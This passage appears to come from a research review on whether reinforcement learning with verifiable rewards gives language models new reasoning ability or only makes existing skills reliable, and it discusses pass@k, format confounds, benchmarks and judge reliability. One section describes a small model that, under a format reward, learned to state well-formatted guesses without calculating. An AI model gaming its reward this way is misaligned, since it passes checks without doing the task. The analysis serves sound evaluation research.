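It is less clear how new the model's method was. The printed failed attempt already proposes the right general approach, keeping track of how much of the sequence has appeared so far, but it goes to the wrong state when a match breaks off. The trained model uses the same approach and gets every transition right. So the result is expansion at 128 attempts, and format is unlikely to explain most of it, but training may have completed a method the model already had in part.

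A second DELTA task uses Python, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar syntax. The program must predict the position of a ball bouncing inside a moving or rotating container. Sun and colleagues trained the same model on six skills and then tested it on combinations it had not seen, such as a container that both rotates and moves. On several of these combinations it solved 60% to 70% of the problems, compared with almost none before training. It stayed near zero on scenes that required a different kind of solution, such as perfectly periodic paths. Both sets of tests require the same kind of Python function, so a model that had only learned to present its code should have improved on both. However, these results are averages over four runs, and they don't show what the starting model could do with hundreds of attempts.

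### The multiplicative barrier

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a simple explanation for how a model can go from apparent inability to frequent success. If a problem needs N steps and they succeed or fail independently, then

P(whole solution) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

where each p is the chance of getting that step right. They call the result a multiplicative barrier, because a model can be fairly good at every step and still almost never complete the chain. If each of ten steps succeeds 50% of the time, the chain succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If training raises each step to 90%, the chain succeeds about 35% of the time.

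The effect grows quickly with length. The last column below gives the number of attempts the weaker model would need for a 50% chance of one complete solution.

| Steps | Each step 50% reliable | Each step 90% reliable | Attempts needed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% | 22 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 710 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 12% | 727,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 4% | 744 million |

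Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training six models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on single operations only. The problems came from four invented or unusual systems of algebra. In one, three letters give the positions of three rotors, and combining two settings means adding the letters as numbers and wrapping around after Z. Combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The test problems required two to five operations in a row, which the models had not practised.

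Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they reached a success rate of at least one in eight on 22.6% of those problems, and averaged about 60% on the ones that met this threshold. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the number of operations rose, as the formula predicts. The product of the step accuracies also correlated with accuracy on whole problems, at between 0.69 and 0.96.

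The decline with length is evidence that errors in the steps matter. A model writes its final answer only once, however long the chain is, so if half of its answers were unreadable, its score would halve at every length but would not fall faster as steps were added. Longer answers can still fail more often for other reasons, such as running out of tokens.

However, this doesn't tell us how much of the 22.6% came from better reasoning. The grader required an exact match with a boxed answer in unfamiliar notation, and Wang and colleagues describe no separate check on format. The average reward during training also began near zero, even though the training problems needed only one operation. The models may have been bad at those operations or may have written the results in the wrong form. Practice on single operations would correct either fault, and the improvement would carry over to longer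 problems.

The paper's example also shows that the conclusion depends on the number of samples. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, the overall success rate is 0.24%, which Wang and colleagues treat as zero at 128 attempts. But a model with that rate would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time.

### New ability, or an old one made reliable?

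Wang and colleagues argue that crossing the barrier creates a new capability, even if the model has gained no new knowledge. They reason that a model can't in practice solve a problem if no realistic amount of sampling produces a solution, although it may be able to do each part. The opposite view is that the model could already do every step, so training only made it consistent. Wu and colleagues proposed much the same mechanism for the Reasoning Gym puzzles on which ProRL keeps its lead.

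By the definitions used here, whether a gain counts as sharpening or expansion depends on the length of the chain. Raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 90% is sharpening in a five-step chain, because the starting model would find the solution within a few dozen attempts. In a thirty-step chain, the same improvement is expansion at any practical number of samples. The change inside the model is the same, so in this case the line between sharpening and expansion is a matter of degree.

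Some of the evidence suggests that models learn more than how to carry out each step reliably. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the model had to practise combining functions, not just using them one at a time. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on separate skills did not reliably carry over to combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved the separate skills as well. Combining skills is therefore a skill in itself, which involves things like deciding which function to apply first and keeping the intermediate result. The models trained by Wang and colleagues may have managed without practice in combining operations because a chain of operations looks like ordinary arithmetic, which they already knew how to work through.

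Reliability on other steps also can't compensate for a missing step, because the steps' probabilities of success multiply and a single zero makes the product zero. *Primitives and Paths* describes a study by Qin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning mainly made a model better at carrying out solutions to problems it already knew how to approach. On less familiar problems, weak planning left a "coverage wall" that better execution did not remove.

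Gains from format stop once nearly every answer is readable, but small gains in per-step reliability can let a model solve much longer problems, even when reliability is already high. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing about 7 steps, while one that does so 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69.

### Arithmetic that no model has seen

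*Reasoning or Memorization?*, which found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was reciting MATH-500 problems from memory, also includes a test designed to rule out memorization. Wu, Zhang and colleagues used a program called RandomCalculation to generate new arithmetic problems of any chosen length. When they trained on these problems, accurate rewards produced steady gains beyond what they took to be the starting model's limit, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

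This contrasts with MATH-500, where random rewards produced most of the gain that correct rewards did. The contrast suggests that the model needs information about which answers are right to improve on fresh problems. It does not fully rule out a format gain, because random rewards don't teach formatting either. Rewarding any readable number would be a better control.

The starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is unusually sensitive to its prompt, so any estimate of its limit depends on how the team prompted it. But the answers are plain numbers, which are easy to extract, and more reliable steps would produce a large gain on long calculations. Better step-by-step accuracy is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the improvement.

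### A curriculum that starts from suspiciously low scores

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, claim that their method expands reasoning capacity on standard mathematics benchmarks. In each round, they sample a model 256 times on each training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solves, fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to a few of them, and then run GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty. After three rounds, average coverage at 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than the starting models', whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

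| Starting model | MATH-500, one attempt: start → curriculum | AIME 2024, 256 attempts: start → ordinary RLVR → curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7% → 63.9% | 40.0% → 26.7% → 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.8% → 67.0% | 46.7% → 50.0% → 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% → 34.4% | 23.3% → 36.7% → 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.2% → 15.4% | 53.3% → 36.7% → 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 15.2% → 26.2% | 16.7% → 13.3% → 20.0% |

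Several of the starting scores are too low to be credible measures of ability. Zeng and colleagues scored the same Qwen2.5-7B at 64.6% on MATH-500 without any training, slightly higher than its score here after the full curriculum. The DeepSeek model, a distilled reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, scores only 15.2% on MATH-500. ProRL's starting model has less than a fifth as many parameters, but it averaged 54.5% over five mathematics benchmarks when Wu and colleagues tested it.

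Cai and colleagues do not state the token budget or the extraction rule. A short budget would explain the odd ranking on AIME, where Llama covers far more problems than Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model, both of which can write very long reasoning. It would also give the trained models an easy way to improve.

The curriculum itself teaches format. The prompt for the teacher's solutions requires a boxed final answer, so each round of fine-tuning shows the model 20 to 43 complete, correctly formatted answers. Ordinary RLVR is a partial control, since it also rewards readable answers. But it raised Qwen2.5-7B only to 24.0% on MATH-500, whereas Zeng and colleagues reached 78.2% from the same model, so this version of ordinary RLVR may not have fixed the format.

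Occasional format errors matter less at 256 attempts, and some of the added coverage may well be real. Across the five models, Cai and colleagues count 538 benchmark problems that the starting models never solved. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed on about 38 that the starting models had solved. These counts don't entirely agree with the published percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the count of unsolved problems is 86, but the percentages imply about 53.

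Even a real increase would not show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because the new solutions came from a teacher. The study is better evidence that a few well-chosen examples can help a model make progress on such problems.

### A weak model that stayed weak

Weak starting models do not always produce an appearance of expansion, so a gain from one is not automatically suspect. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a clear example in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. They trained the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct to calculate probabilities in networks of ten linked variables. Some questions were about what an observation reveals about another variable, some were about the effects of changing a variable, and some were about what would have happened in a given case if a variable had been different.

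A fifth of the reward was for format, which required a readable answer with the right number of probabilities. The rest required the probabilities to be correct to within about 0.01. Training therefore rewarded the smallest model for fixing its formatting. Before training, the model tried to work through the calculation but seldom succeeded. After training, it usually stated an answer without calculating. On all three kinds of question, it did worse than the same model fine-tuned directly on the correct answers.

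Lu and colleagues suggest that the 3B model stopped calculating because its attempts rarely earned a reward. The format reward may have contributed, since a guess in the right format earns as much as a long calculation that ends in the wrong number.

The 7B and 32B models already calculated correctly often enough to learn from their successes. Training made them more likely to eliminate one or two variables at a time, instead of writing out one long sum, and reduced errors such as treating related variables as independent. Lu and colleagues based these findings partly on a language model's reading of 80 answers for each type of question. One author checked a sample and agreed with 25 of 30 of the language model's judgements about errors and 37 of 40 about the method.

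On the third kind of question, reinforcement learning did worse than direct fine-tuning at every model size. None of the models, before or after training, tried the standard method of linking the original network to a copy that represents the imagined case. Describing the method in the prompt made little difference to accuracy. The answers take the same form as those to the other questions, so the shortfall is probably due mainly to the reasoning.

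A weak starting model gives a misleading impression of expansion only if training can easily fix its faults. Unreadable and unfinished answers are easy to fix, but the 3B model's calculation errors were not, and its low starting score seems to have been a fair measure of what it could do. Lu and colleagues scored only the single most likely answer to each question, so their results don't show whether the larger models' gains would remain if the starting models were sampled repeatedly.

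## How can an expansion claim be tested so that the starting model gets a fair score?

A fair test of an expansion claim gives the starting model every reasonable chance at the problems it seems unable to solve before crediting training with them. The test must also avoid crediting the starting model with lucky guesses, which can happen when scoring is generous and the model gets thousands of attempts.

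### Ruling out the other explanations

The easiest check is to read answers that the extractor rejected. With 256 answers to each of a hundred problems, there are too many to read in full, but a text search can find the rejected answers that contain the correct result, and a reader can check whether the model gave it as its answer. Reading a random sample of the rest gives an estimate of how many stopped at the token limit or never addressed the question. If a random sample of 100 rejected answers to a problem includes no correct result, the 95% upper bound on the share of that problem's rejected answers that contain one is about 3%.

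Extractors reject some correct answers even from models whose answers they can usually parse. Yang took 40 problems that the starting models had solved in five to seven of eight attempts and compared an answer marked right with one marked wrong for each. For 12 of the problems, the two answers differed only in form or grading, the same share as for the harder problems described earlier.

Researchers can then rescore both models' saved answers with one lenient extractor, which removes the gain from formatting. They should fix its rules before seeing the scores and base them on both models' mistakes, because rules that correct only one model's mistakes help only that model. The extractor should accept a clearly stated answer in any usual place or notation, but not just any number in the text. If each attempt at an AIME problem mentions 20 different numbers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance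 of being the answer, about 2% of attempts would contain the correct number by accident, and at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly contain it.

Rescoring can't recover an answer the model never wrote, so the starting model also needs new samples, with solved examples in the prompt and a high token limit. Examples sometimes lower a model's score, as they did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it is worth trying several prompts on a separate set of problems and using the best one for each model.

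A short token limit usually hurts the starting model more than the trained one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reports that a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of a starting model's answers but only 12.2% of the trained model's. At 16,000 tokens, the figures were 15.5% and 1.9%. Drawing more samples doesn't necessarily make up for a short limit. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested two small Qwen3.5 models on AIME 2026. When they raised the limit from about 16,000 tokens per answer to about 65,000, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 40.0% to 96.7% with no further training.

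Researchers should use a format-only control to test any problems that the trained model still seems newly able to solve. They train the same starting checkpoint on the same problems for the same number of steps, but reward every finished, readable answer, right or wrong. If this model also solves a problem within the same number of samples, the original gain on that problem didn't depend on rewarding correct answers. The control may wrongly rule out some gains, because format rewards can change more than format. They also led Qwen2.5-Math to use code more often, for example. The control can also miss gains that came from better formatting if the model learns to guess in the right format instead of reasoning. Researchers can check for this by reading its answers.

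Repeating the run from a stronger starting model tests whether the original gain only caught the weaker model up to what better models can already do. If the stronger model solves the problems that the weaker one learned to solve before it gets any reinforcement learning itself, the original result may still be expansion for the weaker checkpoint, but it is weak evidence of what the method adds to a good model. The repeat also needs harder problems, because a model that already solves nearly all the original ones has little room to improve on them.

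For the problems that remain, the researchers should draw fresh samples from the starting model and report the highest success rate consistent with its failures. They shouldn't reuse the original samples, because they chose these problems for having no correct answers in those samples, and in some cases that was bad luck.

### MATH-Beyond, a test built from failures

Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied several of these ideas in MATH-Beyond, a benchmark built from problems that small open models fail. After filtering by answer type and removing questions that needed a picture, they had 34,515 problems. They then dropped every problem that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved within 16 attempts and took a random sample of the rest. Two stronger OpenAI models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-mini, checked the official answers.

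The team also removed questions that appear in standard tests, which left 184 problems. They ran 21 open models on these, with 1,024 attempts per problem, and 181 of the problems went unsolved by at least one model. The core of the benchmark is a set of 41 problems that none of the 11 models the team classed as starting points could solve.

The team tested each of four models trained by reinforcement learning on the problems that its own starting model had failed. The last column below is calculated from a separate count of how many of the 181 problems each model failed. That column isn't in the paper, and it assumes that both counts use the same samples.

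| Trained model | Starting model | Starting model failed | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 115 | 6 | 33 |
| ProRL v1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 115 | 9 | 31 |
| ProRL v2 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 115 | 11 | 38 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | R1-Distill-7B | 99 | 21 | 25 |

A test made only of problems that the starting model failed can show gains but not losses. On the full set, the three smaller models lost far more problems than they gained, a difference too large to be due to chance. Skywork-OR1-7B's 21 gains are the most impressive result in the benchmark, but it also lost 25 problems, which suggests that training may have changed which problems it can solve without increasing the total.

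*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* found a similar pattern on 1,060 new competition problems that did not overlap with the training data, using a 32,000-token limit. The starting model overtook DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not reliably fall behind their starting models.

MATH-Beyond's whole-number answers and careful extraction rules prevent most extraction errors. Token limits are also unlikely to explain the zero scores of the two distilled starting models, which had 32,768 tokens per answer. Even if a model finished only a fifth of its answers, it would have made about 200 complete attempts at each problem.

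The pretrained models' scores of zero are less reliable. Their prompt asked for a boxed answer but included no solved examples. The Qwen2.5-Math models were limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, and one OLMo model to 2,048. Poor prompting may therefore contribute to the benchmark's largest gains, which came from supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning. After that training, Qwen3-4B solved 66 of the 112 problems that its pretrained version had failed, and Qwen3-8B solved 77 of 116. But occasional format failures matter little over 1,024 attempts, so much of this gain is probably real.

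A few of the questions are flawed. Of the 13 problems that all 21 models failed, one asks for an estimate of a number, but the official answer is the exact value, 1,416,528, so a good estimate is marked wrong. Another question appears twice in a printed sample of ten from the core set. The team also did not train any models itself, so the benchmark has no format-only control.

### When the starting model gets lucky

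Most of these steps can only raise the starting model's score, and they will sometimes raise it too high. For example, MATH-Beyond argues that a checker should accept a correct boxed answer even if the model later boxes a different number. This avoids some false zeros, but it also credits an answer that the model abandoned.

Lucky answers matter most on hard problems. Suppose a model reasons soundly in one of every 1,000 attempts, and 90% of those sound attempts reach the right answer. If one in 1,000 of its other attempts reaches the right answer by luck, slightly more than half of its correct answers come from flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand and found sound solutions to most of the problems they examined, but their AIME check covered only six problems.

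*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that can be applied to many more answers. CoT-Pass@K uses the pass@k formula but counts an answer only if the result is correct and a language model approves the chain of thought, the reasoning written before the result. If 4 of 256 answers to a problem are correct but the judge rejects the reasoning in all four, pass@256 is 100% and CoT-Pass@256 is zero. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters. It assessed each correct answer three times, and the team reported separate results for requiring at least one, at least two or all three approvals.

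The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the model trained from it. When only final answers were graded, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be judged correct, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, which the starting model solves within a few attempts. It showed no improvement on Minerva Math, perhaps because DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers.

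The judge should catch cases like one of the starting model's answers to an AIME 2024 problem about a distance inside a tetrahedron. The model sets up a determinant with several wrong entries, never evaluates it, and then gives the correct final answer, 104. It didn't work out the number and may have guessed or remembered it.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone could improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups, GRPO's average advantage is

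for sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

for flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a model has a bias that happens to produce the right answer.

### Can a language model check the reasoning?

CoT-Pass@K depends on its judge's ability to detect flawed reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues introduced errors into 720 correct solutions and tested three judges on them, including the metric's original judge. The table shows how often a majority of each judge's verdicts approved a flawed solution.

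| Change to the solution | Original judge | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number in the middle altered | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Final answer altered | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Correct answer replaced by the same wrong number throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

Altering a number in the middle of the reasoning did not change any judge's verdicts. The two larger judges passed wrong answers more often when the reasoning supported those answers, which suggests that they mainly checked whether the reasoning and the answer matched. The original judge passed most of the wrong answers whether or not the reasoning supported them. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) reports a related mistake by three leading models, which gave high completeness scores to reasoning with substantial parts missing.

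Altering one number is a mild test, though, because most of these solutions were many thousands of tokens long, and a single wrong digit, with the following steps unchanged, looks much like a typing error. A judge that misses it might still catch a far worse error, like the one in the tetrahedron answer. The judges also rejected a much larger share of correct answers where luck was most likely. Qwen3.6 approved 74% of correct answers from older Qwen2.5 models on problems that a model solved in more than half of its 64 attempts, but only 23% on problems it solved once or twice.

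The AIME result from Wen and colleagues is therefore only suggestive. A judge that missed errors equally often in both models' answers would tend to shrink the gap between them. But if training mainly made the answers look more orderly, the judge could create a gap even though the reasoning was no better. To settle this, people would have to read answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

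The measure may also add little for newer models. Requiring approved reasoning lowered coverage at 64 attempts by 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026) give further evidence that rare correct answers are often unsound in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. They studied three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, looking at the training problems each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. On 17% to 30% of these problems, the model produced correct answers during training but still ended below 10%. Reusing earlier correct answers, so that every group of answers contained one, didn't help.

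The team then had GPT-5-mini rate the reasoning behind correct answers from the smallest model. The ratings were lowest on the problems that the model failed to learn, and they stayed low during training. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a region where no coordinate is negative. It described the region as a flat square with corners at negative coordinates, calculated an area of 256, multiplied it by one-eighth without justification, and got the correct volume of 32.

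A starting model that solves a hard problem once or twice in hundreds of attempts may therefore have no usable method for it, and counting the problem as solved would understate what training added. The trained model may also lack a usable method for problems it rarely solves, including the few new ones that ProRL solved in MATH-Beyond. These ratings also come from a language model, and the finding may not hold for larger models.

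### Reporting standards

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a position paper, proposes a minimum standard for such studies. Researchers should draw the same number of samples from the starting model and the trained model under the same settings, plot the score against the number of samples (k), and repeat the evaluation with at least three random seeds. They should also check each benchmark for questions that appeared in the model's training data, and include at least one benchmark that appears to have none.

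The paper also recommends reporting the share of questions each model leaves unanswered, its accuracy on the questions both models answered, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. In a test on factual questions, for example, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no readable answer to 1,136 questions, and a distilled model of the same size to only 102. Yet on the questions both answered, the distilled model was slightly less accurate, at 10.5% against 12.5%.

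When a language model scores the answers, the position paper's standard requires researchers to vary the model's instructions and report how much the scores change. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend the more direct check of giving the judge solutions with known errors and publishing how many it accepts. The position paper's standard would catch unequal sampling and many unanswered questions, but it doesn't include a format-only control or a repeat of the experiment from a stronger starting model.

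### One claim, followed through

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team trains a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The team tests the model before and after training on 200 problems, drawing 256 samples per problem, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per sample, and counting only boxed answers. The trained model solves 45 problems that the starting model never solves, and fails on 5 that the starting model solves. The team reports that reinforcement learning expanded the model's reasoning on 45 problems.

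| Check | Result | Problems still counted as new |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | | 45 |
| Read rejected answers and rescore with one lenient extractor | The starting model had already solved 14 | 31 |
| Add solved examples and allow 32,000 tokens | The starting model solves 9 more | 22 |
| Read the accepted solutions | The starting model solved 3 only by luck, and the trained model solved 2 only by luck | 23 |
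| Train a format-only control | The control solves 8 | 15 |
| Draw 2,048 fresh samples per problem | The starting model solves 5 | 10 |

With 95% confidence, the starting model's success rate on each of the ten remaining problems is below about 0.15%, or 1 in 684. If the trained model solves them in 20% of its attempts, training has raised the rate more than a hundredfold, and the result counts as expansion at 2,048 samples. Rescoring the trained model the same way recovers one of the five problems it had lost, which leaves four lost and a net gain of six.

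The team then samples a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, which solves seven of the ten problems before any reinforcement learning. After training with the same method, it also solves one of the other three. The method expanded what the small model could do, but mostly to problems that a stronger starting model could already solve. One new problem is too few to show that the method also expands the larger model's reasoning, so the team would need a harder set of problems to find out.
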